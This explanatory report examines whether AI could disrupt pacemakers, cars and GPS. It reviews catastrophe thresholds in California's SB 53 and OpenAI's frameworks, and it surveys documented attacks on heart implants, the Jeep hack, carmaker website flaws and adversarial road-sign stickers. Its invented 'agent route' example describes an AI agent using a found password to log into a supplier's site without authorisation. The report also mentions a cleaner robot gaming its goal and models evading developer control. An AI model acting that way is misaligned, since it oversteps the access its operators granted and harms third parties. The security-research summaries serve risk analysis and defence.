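# Whether AI could disrupt pacemakers, vehicles and GPS, and how such failures compare with other catastrophic risks

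## The claim, the three systems and what counts as a catastrophe

A pacemaker is a small battery-powered computer, implanted in the chest, that sends the heart a weak electrical pulse when it beats too slowly. An implanted defibrillator can also give a strong shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. Modern cars contain dozens of computers, and many cars have a mobile-data connection. In some cities, robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human driver. GPS is one of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) and is run by the United States. These systems broadcast timed radio signals, which receivers use to work out where they are and what time it is. Drivers use GPS for navigation, and ships, aircraft, telephone networks and power grids use it too.

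Pacemakers, vehicles and GPS all run on software, which can fail or be hacked, and warnings about artificial intelligence often start from that fact. The best-known of these warnings is in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory web page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The institute argues that a laptop crash or hack may be little more than a nuisance, but that it matters much more that an AI system does what people want when it runs "your car, your airplane, your pacemaker", an automated trading system or the power grid. The page is undated, but it mentions a 2015 conference and links to talks from 2017, so it took its present form in 2017 or later.

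The sentence compares stakes without giving a probability or a number of deaths, and the institute presents it as a near-term reason for research on AI safety. Where the same page covers how AI could become truly dangerous, the examples are autonomous weapons and a superintelligent system that wrecks the environment while pursuing a goal somebody gave it, and pacemakers are not mentioned again. It is hard to disagree that a crashed pacemaker is worse than a crashed laptop, but whether such failures could add up to a catastrophe is a much harder question, which the institute does not try to answer there.

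*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Russell, Dewey and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, explains the four areas of research the institute has in mind. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means that a system that meets those requirements also has no unwanted behaviour. Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control means that a human can still step in once it is running.

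The difference between verification and validity matters for machines that keep people alive. A proof about software has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies these requirements". Software with such a proof can still fail if an assumption is false or a requirement is wrong. Russell and his co-authors illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can keep emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. To illustrate a false assumption, suppose engineers prove that a pacemaker will pace whenever it senses no heartbeat. If a damaged wire produces electrical noise that looks like heartbeats, the pacemaker will withhold its pulses while the patient's heart is stopped, even though its code is correct.

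Russell and colleagues also argue that even if such dangers seem remote, a non-negligible probability of trouble is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. But their argument is about AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, and it supports funding research. It doesn't help estimate how likely any particular disaster is.

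### Three routes to harm

On the malfunction route, a system's own software or AI fails without an attack. For example, a car's automatic braking system might mistake the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and stop the car abruptly on a motorway.

In the attack route, people break into a system or deceive it, with or without help from AI. Car thieves already do this by picking up the radio signal from a key inside a house and relaying it to the car outside, which lets them drive it away.

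The agent route is newer. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, opening websites and using other software. In this route, the agent causes harm by acting on outside systems without its operators' authorisation. Suppose an office asks an agent to collect delivery dates from a supplier whose site requires a login. The agent finds an old password in a shared folder and uses it to log in, although nobody at the office told it to break in or wished the supplier any harm.

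Others divide the subject in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) attributes AI failures to poor design, deliberate subversion, or systems doing what people tell them rather than what people want. That last category is wider than the agent route, since it includes the vacuum cleaner example, which doesn't involve anyone else's computer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, attributed potential mass harm from dangerous AI capabilities to malicious people, misaligned systems or failures in the AI itself.

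The routes need separate treatment because past experience is a better guide to some than to others. Engineers can count malfunctions and, if conditions stay the same, expect a similar number next year. Attackers choose when and whom to attack and change their methods when defences improve, so a decade without attacks may mean only that nobody with the skill had a motive. An agent can cause harm without wanting to hurt anyone, but it must be able to get in and have a path from the machine it runs on to the machine it damages. The routes still overlap in the code. Russell and colleagues point out that resistance to low-level break-ins depends closely on freedom from bugs, and a bug that would cause only a rare malfunction by itself may also let an intruder in.

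### Failures with a common cause

One failed pacemaker can kill one person. For hundreds or thousands to die, many devices have to fail together, which can happen when they share software, a supplier, a network or a signal. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Some invented numbers show how much a shared cause of failure changes the risk. If a million implants each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a serious fault in a given year, and the faults are independent, about ten patients a year will have one. The chance that more than 50 will is far below one in a billion. If the only danger is instead a bad update that causes a fault in every implant, with the same one-in-100,000 chance per year, the long-run average is still ten faults a year. But almost every year has none, and one year in 100,000 has a million. The chance of more than 50 faults in a given year is now one in 100,000.

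In the second case, the safety record would look perfect until the disaster, so a low count of past failures is weak evidence about common-cause failures. Better evidence comes from examining what the units share and what could stop a fault from reaching all of them, such as a rule that new software goes to a small group of devices first.

Heart devices of one model share the maker's software, and those that report to a hospital from home also share the maker's servers. Cars of one brand may share over-the-air updates, meaning new software sent by radio or over the internet. The robotaxis in a fleet run the same driving software, so they are liable to make the same mistake in the same situation. GNSS receivers share the satellites' signals. A strong enough jammer, a transmitter that drowns out those signals with radio noise, can make every receiver within reach lose its position and time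 at once, regardless of manufacturer. Whether anyone is hurt, and how many, depends on what each receiver was being used for and what backup it had.

### Where the AI actually is

"AI" refers to very different things in these systems. Today it mostly means machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

A robotaxi relies on machine learning for much of its driving. Trained models identify pedestrians, cyclists and other cars from the sensor data, predict where they will go next, and help choose the path. An error in a model can cause a collision within a second or so, with nobody at the wheel to correct it. An ordinary connected car may also use trained models for lane-keeping or emergency braking, but conventional programs run the engine, the locks and most of the internal network. An attacker could break into those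 programs even if the car contained no AI.

Heart devices use machine learning mainly to sort recordings of heart rhythm. The implant makes the recordings and sends them out, and trained software filters out false alarms before a clinician looks at them. A mistake by the software can hide a real warning or waste a nurse's time on a false one. The pacing itself follows fixed rules about timing and voltage, with settings that the clinician chooses.

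The GPS signal has practically no AI in it. Satellites with atomic clocks broadcast coded signals, and a receiver uses geometry to calculate its position from their arrival times. Some engineers use machine learning at the receiving end, for instance to recognise spoofing, in which false satellite signals make a receiver report the wrong position or time.

So the institute's sentence fits a robotaxi well and a pacemaker rather badly. To disrupt pacemakers or GPS, AI would mostly have to act from outside, either as an attacker's tool or as an agent that accesses systems without permission. Driverless cars are exposed to those routes too, but the AI already controlling them could also malfunction.

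### Four thresholds for a catastrophe

People who disagree about whether these failures could be catastrophic may be using different numerical thresholds for a catastrophe. Four thresholds are common, and the highest is vastly larger than the lowest.

The lowest threshold is a legal one. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident causing "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property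 damage or loss. Legislators lowered the casualty threshold before passing the bill; an earlier analysis by the California Assembly puts it at more than 100 people.

The conditions on cause narrow this definition far more than the numbers do. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Pacemaker software falls far below that threshold, and a model that only drives cars would probably not count as general-purpose, however much computing its training took.

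OpenAI sets its own threshold much higher. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same scale of economic damage but referred only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". Because OpenAI must also obey the California law, its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the company's other policy may define catastrophe differently. The financial threshold in the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is at least a hundred times higher.

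The two highest thresholds are the death of 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people today, and human extinction. Both come from debates about the survival of civilisation. No statute defines either, so anyone who uses them has to settle details such as the period over which deaths count and whether a few thousand survivors would still amount to extinction. Failures of heart implants alone could not reach even the 10% threshold, because far fewer than 800 million people have one.

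Some invented cases show how the two lower thresholds work in practice.

| Invented case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | "Severe harm" for OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update stops implants from pacing; 60 patients die | No, there is no frontier model | No, too few deaths |
| Criminals attack implants with a frontier model's advice and direct every step themselves; 60 patients die | Probably not, because people supervised the model | No, too few deaths |
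| An unsupervised agent built on a frontier model breaks into a car fleet's servers; 60 people die in crashes | Yes | No, too few deaths |
| The same break-in kills 3,000 people | Yes | Yes |
| People jam satellite signals around a port; losses reach $2 billion | No, there is no frontier model | No, too little damage |

Sixty people die in each of the first three cases, but only one case meets the California definition. The definition excludes almost all of the malfunction route and a good part of the attack route. These exclusions are reasonable in a law about frontier models, but they make the definition a poor guide to how dangerous a pacemaker or a car is.

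"Plausible" is as vague as "catastrophic". One of the five tests OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track most closely is called "plausible", and it requires only that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. Many disasters meet that standard, including some that will almost certainly never happen. Another test is stricter for the subject of this report. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale and for the same cost with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. Ordinary jamming fails this test because it requires only a radio transmitter.

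The plausibility of a catastrophe therefore depends on the threshold and the route, and no single kind of evidence covers every combination. Laboratory attacks can show that a pathway exists, usually for one model of implant or car and under conditions the researchers chose. Records of recalls, crashes and signal outages show how often things go wrong in use, but they have the weakness about common-cause failures described above. Tests against simulated industrial controls measure what AI models can do when given the task, while real intrusions show what attackers and agents have done. For events larger than any on record, the only evidence is expert forecasts and calculations of scale, which are no more reliable than their assumptions.

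## Laboratory attacks on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators

Since 2008, security researchers have repeatedly hacked implanted heart devices in laboratories. Several of the implants they tested accepted correctly formatted commands from any radio. Hundreds of thousands of patients may carry an implant with the same flaw, but an attacker who has to stand next to each patient can't exploit it in all of them. The danger therefore depends on how an implant sends and receives data.

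### The implant and the equipment around it

Most implants reach the internet only through a second device, such as a bedside monitor or a phone (*Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations*, 2024). *Experimental Security Analysis of Connected Pacemakers* (Bour, Moe and Borgaonkar, 2022) describes the whole chain from implant to internet for one manufacturer's equipment.

If a pacemaker's programming goes wrong, the device switches to a fail-safe mode that keeps up a constant pulse until a technician can reprogram it.

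The programmer is a computer in the clinic that has more power over a single patient than any other part of the system. A clinician holds its reading head close to the patient's chest to read the implant's data and change how the implant treats the heart.

The bedside monitor collects data from the implant, for instance at 2 a.m. every night, and sends it over a mobile or telephone network to the manufacturer's servers, which process it and show it to the clinician on a website. None of this requires the monitor or the servers to change anything in the implant, and whether they can depends on the manufacturer's design. BIOTRONIK, a German manufacturer, states that its implants accept no commands over any long-distance link. A doctor interviewed for *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)* (2015) said that clinicians could read a pacemaker's data remotely but couldn't reprogram it, and thought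 the companies were worried about liability.

An attacker whose radio works over a few centimetres has to get next to the patient, while one with a range of five metres could reach a patient across a room. Each monitor is normally paired with one patient's implant, which also limits an attack. If data flows only from the implants to the manufacturer's servers, even someone who controlled the servers couldn't reprogram an implant. They might still hide a warning from the clinic, which could hurt a patient who needed treatment. But if implants accepted commands from the servers, one break-in could affect every patient on the network.

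### From a few centimetres to across a room

The first published attack was on a single Medtronic defibrillator, a Maximo DR, a model sold in the US since 2003. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues partly decoded its radio signals, then imitated them with a general-purpose, software-controlled radio. From up to several centimetres away, they read the patient's name and diagnosis, changed the settings, turned off therapies and made the device deliver a shock. They also found evidence that an attacker could keep the device communicating indefinitely, which might drain its battery.

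The team did all of this on a laboratory bench and didn't try to make the attacks work from farther away. They knew of no patient who had been harmed by a malicious attack on an implant. Some of the attacks could be done with a commercial programmer instead of special equipment, and the programmers that the team tried had no technical safeguards against unauthorised use.

A password on an implant could lock out attackers, but also an emergency doctor who may need to adjust the implant of an unconscious stranger. Encryption also uses power, and replacing an empty battery requires surgery. Halperin and colleagues built prototype defences that drew their power from the incoming radio signal instead of the battery. One sounded an alarm when somebody tried to communicate with the implant, which warned the patient without blocking access. Another required a cryptographic key, and a third transmitted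 the key as a sound that the patient could feel.

In October 2012 Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the security company IOActive, showed a video at a Melbourne conference of himself using a laptop to make a heart device deliver an 830-volt shock. Press reports gave the attack's range as roughly 10 to 15 metres. Jack died in July 2013, days before he was to give a talk on heart implants in Las Vegas. He never published the work in full, so other researchers can't check which devices it worked on or what preparation it needed. His demonstration is still a reason to take longer ranges seriously.

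Better evidence for attacks from across a room came in 2016, when Eduard Marin and colleagues decoded the complete radio protocol of a then-current defibrillator with a range of two to five metres. They used inexpensive equipment and didn't need physical access to the device. According to a summary by Bour and colleagues, Marin's team read private data that the manufacturer had only disguised, and kept the implant active in a way that would drastically shorten its battery life. The implant also accepted recorded commands when the team played them back, which is worrying because an attacker can replay a command without understanding it.

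### The dispute over St. Jude's implants

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm, published claims that hackers could harm or kill patients who had implants from St. Jude Medical, an American manufacturer. Muddy Waters had done the research with a security company called MedSec. It was a short seller, a firm that profits when a company's share price falls, so it stood to gain from alarming investors.

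According to Bour and colleagues, the attacks involved taking over a bedside monitor and using it to drain an implant's battery or force a potentially fatal heart rhythm. About 260,000 of the monitors were in patients' homes. The Washington Times (2017) reported that St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation.

Outside experts disagreed at first. Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Kevin Fu from the 2008 team, argued that in one demonstration, the implant Muddy Waters said had crashed could have been working normally. Bishop Fox, a security company working for Muddy Waters' side in the lawsuit, said it had reproduced attacks.

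US regulators confirmed MedSec's main claim, that the flaws were real. In January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that someone could use a monitor to reach a patient's implant and change its programming (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). St. Jude, by then owned by Abbott, automatically sent a software fix to the monitors. A government cybersecurity team cautioned that the fix did not cover every known problem, Fortune (2017) reported. Abbott later settled the case against Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* (2018).

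The episode also showed that some manufacturers choose one-way data flow, but that it can't be assumed for every implant. In St. Jude's system, an attacker could reach the implant through the bedside monitor. But controlling one monitor is very different from controlling 260,000, and neither the FDA's warning nor the summary by Bour and colleagues describes an attack on all of them at once.

### The 2017 recall as a trade-off

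The monitor fix did not correct flaws in the implants. On 29 August 2017 the FDA announced new firmware, the software built into a device, for 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. RAPS, a society for medical regulation professionals, calls this the first FDA recall over cybersecurity. No patient needed a pacemaker removed, since a recall can also mean correcting a device in place.

The US government advisory *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (CISA, 2017) says that an attacker would have to be nearby and highly skilled. Such an attacker could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending commands, or drain its battery by repeatedly waking its radio.

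FDA's notice to patients, *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), says the update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The notice also gives failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates, from which we can estimate how many updates would fail if every patient had this one. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* (2017) reports another 280,000 affected pacemakers in other countries, and the last column below assumes the same failure rates there.

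| Result of a failed update | Published rate | Expected cases among 465,000 | Expected cases among 745,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | 749 | 1,199 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 | 171 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 | 22 |

The first result mostly leaves patients where they started. A clinician can restore lost settings from a copy, which the FDA told clinics to keep. The 14 complete failures are the most serious result, while no attacker was known to have harmed anyone through these flaws.

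Those numbers alone weigh against the update, but a pacemaker that fails during an update does so in front of a clinician, whereas an attack could happen anywhere. For patients who depend on pacing, the FDA advised doing the update where a temporary pacemaker was at hand. The count of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the period it covers was before the flaws were public.

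The short range of these attacks limits how many patients an attacker could reach. The United States had about 325 million people in 2017, so roughly one in 700 had an affected pacemaker. If an attack worked over five metres, the longest range in Marin's study, about 157 people would be within reach in a crowd with two people per square metre. There would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them had an affected pacemaker, so an attacker would have to search about 60 such crowds to find 14 patients. This is only a rough guide, because patients are not spread evenly. For most people an attack was probably less likely than a failed update, but a few people with powerful enemies had more reason to worry. Former US vice-president Dick Cheney had his implant modified over fears of such an attack, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* (2026).

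The FDA advised doctors not to replace the pacemakers as a precaution, and to discuss the update at the next regular visit. That advice fits this uncertainty fairly well. In *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* (2017), medical security engineer Stephanie Domas told Fox Business that doctors had never before had to weigh a cyber threat against a fix with its own safety risks.

Many patients didn't get the update quickly. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients had it at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The expected failure rate was one in 33,000, so a study of a few thousand people would probably have found none.

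Requiring a visit slowed the fix, but it was also a safeguard. According to the FDA's notice, clinics couldn't install this firmware through the home-monitoring network. A faulty or malicious version would therefore have reached patients one appointment at a time, and doctors could have stopped installing it after the first few failures.

### Later radio attacks

In March 2019 the FDA and other US officials warned about Conexus, the radio system in some Medtronic defibrillators. According to the FDA warning quoted by RAPS, Conexus had no encryption and no way to check who was sending a command or whether they had permission. Medtronic (2019) said that its pacemakers didn't use Conexus and that it knew of no attack or harm.

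CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* rates the flaws 9.3 out of 10 for severity and says that an attack would not be complicated. The worst of the Abbott flaws scored 7.5. These scores reflect how easy an attack is and how much damage it does to a target, but not how many patients an attacker could reach. An attack on Conexus still required being close to the implant or the equipment that communicates with it.

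Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher, started a longer project on Biotronik's equipment in 2015, after living with a pacemaker for four years. In mnemonic's *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers* (2020), she describes buying used bedside monitors on eBay and gathering a team that later included six master's students. They worked with SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and the university NTNU.

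Bour and colleagues compared three generations of the monitor, and their attacks reached both the monitors and the data they carried. In the laboratory, the team got a monitor to connect to a fake mobile-phone mast. Because the monitor didn't check what it was communicating with, they could place themselves between it and a simulated version of the manufacturer's server. They also recovered passwords and encryption keys from monitors they had physical access to. They concluded that security had improved but still lagged behind common practice.

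None of these flaws let the researchers reprogram a pacemaker. SINTEF called the attack feasible but not practical, and said it couldn't be used to harm a patient. Biotronik said this was because its monitors cannot alter an implant. The company had an interest in saying so, but the researchers, who had discussed each flaw with it, agreed that harm to patients was very unlikely. Moe wrote that she was finally reassured that hackers posed no immediate risk to her pacemaker, although she was unhappy with the encryption of her data.

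In 2026 Moe, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen moved on from the monitor to study Biotronik's Evia DR-T pacemaker and the older ICS 3000 programmer. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026), a brief second-hand account, reports that they found no check on who could change the pacemaker's settings or firmware. They also demonstrated some attacks on the pacemaker itself from close range.

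The new attacks don't contradict Biotronik's claim about long-distance commands, because they were at close range, where a clinic programmer would normally work. But they do weaken an earlier reassurance from Biotronik, in a statement about a student thesis on the same programmer, that current programmer software can require individual passwords. A password keeps strangers from using the programmer, but it can't protect an implant that accepts commands from any suitable radio.

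### Flaws that could reach many patients

The radio attacks demonstrated so far could endanger one or a few patients at a time. Flaws in the clinic's equipment or the manufacturer's servers could affect many patients at once, but fewer of these flaws have been reported, and most exposed only data.

The most serious flaw was in the computers, called programmers, that Medtronic supplied to clinics for adjusting implants. Menon explains that the programmers downloaded software from Medtronic's network without checking that they were using the secure connection meant to protect it. Someone who exploited this flaw could have changed how a programmer worked. In principle, that programmer could then have given wrong settings to the implant of every patient who came to the clinic until somebody noticed. In October 2018 the FDA approved an update that cut the programmers off from the download network,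 so company representatives had to bring new software on USB drives.

Students in Moe's project found a smaller version of the same problem in the Biotronik programmer. According to SINTEF, all programmers of that type used the same built-in key to encrypt exported patient data. Anyone who extracted the key from one programmer could read data exported from the others, but could not use it to control implants. Biotronik replied that the students had studied software from 2011 and that later updates had dealt with the weaknesses.

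Medtronic's servers had flaws too. In 2025 the company took a test copy of CareLink, the website where doctors view data from its heart implants, to a hacking conference and invited researchers to attack it. They found four flaws that could have let an attacker identify users, work out valid passwords and see user information. Medtronic fixed the flaws in December, without patients or clinics having to do anything. Medtronic (2025) says that the flaws were in a non-medical part of the system and couldn't directly harm patients, and that it knew of no attacks that had used them. Medtronic's bulletin on the MyCareLink monitor (2025) describes flaws in its bedside monitors, which an attacker could exploit only by tampering with each monitor by hand.

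The risk from shared designs and suppliers is harder to assess. Billy Rios, who studied equipment from the four largest manufacturers, wrote on his blog, xs sniper, that their systems were surprisingly similar. His company found thousands of outdated software components in the programmers of all four, according to FDAnews' *Cardiac Devices Pose Cybersecurity Challenges, Study Finds* (2017). Similar designs make similar mistakes likely, but an attack that works on one brand wouldn't automatically work on another, since each brand has its own radio protocol. A flaw in a software component that several brands share is more dangerous. Menon counted 18 FDA cybersecurity alerts between 2013 and January 2025. Several were about components that many kinds of medical device use, and five were about heart implants or their programmers and monitors. The FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths from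 any of the 18.

Much of the work in these experiments was decoding unfamiliar signals and software, which took Moe's group of students and volunteers years. An AI model that is good at analysing code could shorten that work and make the "high skill" in CISA's assessment less of a barrier. It couldn't make a radio signal travel further or make an implant accept commands over a link that has no function for them. AI is more likely to make a difference in attacks on servers and update systems, because they run on ordinary web and network software and an attacker can reach them from anywhere. The published accounts of the 2025 and 2026 findings credit human researchers and don't describe any use of AI.

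### US rules and older implants

US law now makes manufacturers deal with many of these problems before they sell a device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be open to attack. A manufacturer applying to sell one must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale. It must also provide updates, list the device's software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the list shows whether the device contains that component.

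The February 2026 version of the FDA's guidance describes the evidence the agency expects in an application, such as an analysis of possible attacks and the results of security tests. The guidance is a set of recommendations, so a manufacturer may meet the binding legal requirements in another way.

The requirements apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. Models the FDA authorised on earlier applications are exempt unless the manufacturer changes them enough to need a new review. Pacemakers last around ten years, so many patients will carry older designs into the 2030s. The FDA can still warn about those implants or oversee a recall, as it did in 2017, but it can't overcome the limits of old hardware. Some of Abbott's defibrillators couldn't accept its 2018 firmware update, and the alternative was to turn off their radio communication. That protects a patient from radio attacks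 but ends wireless home monitoring, which helps doctors find heart problems and failing devices sooner.

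## Experiments on taking control of cars and misleading their sensors

An attacker usually has to get close to a patient to interfere with a heart implant, but may be able to reach a car from another city through its mobile-data connection. Since 2011 researchers have broken into cars this way several times, though only some of their attacks reached the brakes or the steering. Other researchers try to fool a car's cameras and other sensors without breaking into its computers, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign.

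### From the phone connection to the brakes

A modern car contains a network of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes and door locks. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues) cites an estimate of up to 70 in a luxury car. Most of these computers exchange short messages over shared wiring called a CAN bus (controller area network), which allows features such as a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up. But any computer on a bus can send messages to all the others on it, and the original CAN design has no way to check where a message came from.

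Some of these computers also communicate with the outside world. The telematics unit is a built-in mobile phone that can call for help after a crash, report faults to the maker and receive commands such as "unlock the doors". Many newer cars also receive over-the-air software updates through a similar connection. An attacker who takes over only the telematics unit or the radio might track the car or annoy the driver. To cause a crash, the attacker would normally have to get messages from there to the brakes, steering or engine.

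In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher of the University of Washington and colleagues connected their own equipment to a car's internal network and sent messages that could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Critics replied that anyone who can get inside a car can also cut its brake lines.

The same group answered the critics a year later. Checkoway and colleagues reached the systems that control a mass-produced saloon through a mechanic's diagnostic equipment, a music disc, Bluetooth and the car's phone connection. An attacker who hacked a dealership's diagnostic computer could use it to attack every car that came in for service. Medtronic's programmers, the devices clinics use to adjust heart implants, posed a similar risk to patients.

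The phone connection worked at any distance. The team sent a single command to two cars more than 1,000 miles apart, and both responded at the same moment. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime. The team knew of no real attacks on cars, and called it highly speculative that terrorists might disable the brakes of many cars at once. They looked more closely at theft, and showed that a hacker could unlock and start a car remotely so that an unskilled accomplice could drive it away.

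### The Jeep hack and the recall of 1.4 million vehicles

Neither paper named the car or described the attacks in full. Two other researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, later demonstrated attacks on a Ford and a Toyota. The industry replied that they had needed physical access to the cars, so Miller and Valasek compared the designs of many models and chose a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because its radio was connected to both its internal networks.

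Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, describe how they could reach the Jeep over a mobile network from anywhere in the United States. The radio's main chip, which they took over first, couldn't send messages to the brakes or steering. A second chip in the radio could, so they replaced its software with their own.

Fortune (2015) reported their best-known demonstration, in which they hacked the Jeep from miles away while Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove it on a highway. Greenberg wrote that his accelerator stopped working in traffic, but that the hackers disabled his brakes only later, in an empty lot.

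That difference is partly due to how the Jeep was built. To disable the brakes or take full control of the steering, Valasek and Miller needed commands meant for mechanics, which most of the car's computers ignore above about 5 to 10 mph. In 2016 the pair got past this limit, but they used a laptop plugged into the car. The Jeep was also harder to trick into braking for an imaginary obstacle than the Toyota they had tested earlier. The Jeep's brake computer turned off automatic collision braking when it received contradictory messages.

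Valasek and Miller also estimated how many vehicles had the flaw, using a method biologists developed to count wild animals. The fewer times a search finds the same car again, the higher the estimate. One search found 2,695 vehicles with only 21 repeats, which led to an estimate of 292,000 to 471,000. Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, later recalled about 1.4 million, so the estimate was probably too low. The researchers warned that a hacked car could search for others and infect them, so a program could in principle spread from car to car, but they did not build one.

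The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler about the underlying flaw in October 2014, but the company did not release a fix until 16 July 2015, days before the story appeared in Wired. The mobile carrier closed the long-range route on 22 July, according to the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*, 2017), or on 24 July, according to Valasek and Miller. After that, an attacker would have had to be within about 30 metres of the car, and only the roughly 3% of owners who paid for its Wi-Fi hotspot were still exposed.

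Fixing the cars themselves took much longer, because the company had to mail owners a USB drive or install the software at a dealer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), only 38% of the vehicles were counted as dealt with in the first report, in October 2015, and almost 99% by July 2017. The shared mobile network that had exposed all of these vehicles to attack also let one company protect nearly all of them at once.

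In the recall report, Fiat Chrysler says that the attack required "physical access to a subject vehicle" and a long period of work. Valasek and Miller say that it required no physical contact with the target. Both claims can be true if the company meant that attackers first need one car to study, such as the Jeep that Valasek and Miller bought. But that requirement would do little to protect the other 1.4 million cars.

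### Website flaws at Kia and Subaru

The next flaws were in carmakers' websites, so an attacker could use them without breaking into a car's computers. In June 2024 security researcher Sam Curry and his collaborators found that they could take over many functions of a Kia if they knew its licence plate. Curry says in *Hacking Kia* that this took about 30 seconds and worked even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's online service. An attacker could also have added themselves as a second user without the owner knowing.

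On most recent Kias, an attacker could find the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop the engine, and use the horn and lights. Some models also gave access to a camera, while many older ones allowed only tracking or nothing. SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking* reports that Kia introduced a fix in mid-August. According to Curry, Kia confirmed that nobody had used the flaws maliciously.

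In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar flaw in a website for Subaru employees. Curry's *Hacking Subaru*, published in January 2025, says the flaw gave them access to all customer accounts and vehicles in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could see where a car had been over the past year, accurate to within five metres. With a friend's permission, they added themselves to her account and unlocked her car, and she received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report.

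Curry's lists of functions for the two brands include no control over brakes or steering, so the obvious dangers were theft and stalking. These can be serious for an individual but are far smaller in scale than thousands of cars crashing at once. Curry thought such systems were hard to secure because so many employees need broad access to do their jobs. An employee in Texas looking up a customer in California wouldn't set off an alarm.

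### Misleading a car's cameras and lidar

Image-recognition models can react to patterns that people ignore, so researchers can design stickers that make a model misread a road sign while a human driver still reads it correctly. In a 2018 study, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a research model to read it as a speed limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions.

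But most of this work tested research models, not cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether the attacks also worked on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They recreated three published methods of hiding a sign from a camera, including one from Eykholt's group, and confirmed that their versions worked on research models. Then they drove four recent cars from major brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

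The team tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on research models other than those the attacks were designed for.

Attacks of this kind often fail on an unfamiliar AI model, and carmakers keep their models secret. Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory of signs may be another major reason they fail. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second. The sign was still in memory a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and the cars cleared it only after passing the spot.

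To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could recognise the sign. Suppose a car makes 20 independent attempts to recognise a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign 90% of the time. The chance that they hide it all 20 times is only about 12%. Faking a sign is easier, because the car has to be fooled only once. If a fake fools the camera just 5% of the time, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 attempts is about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a camera that misses a sign once is likely to miss it again a moment later, but hiding a sign is still harder than faking one.

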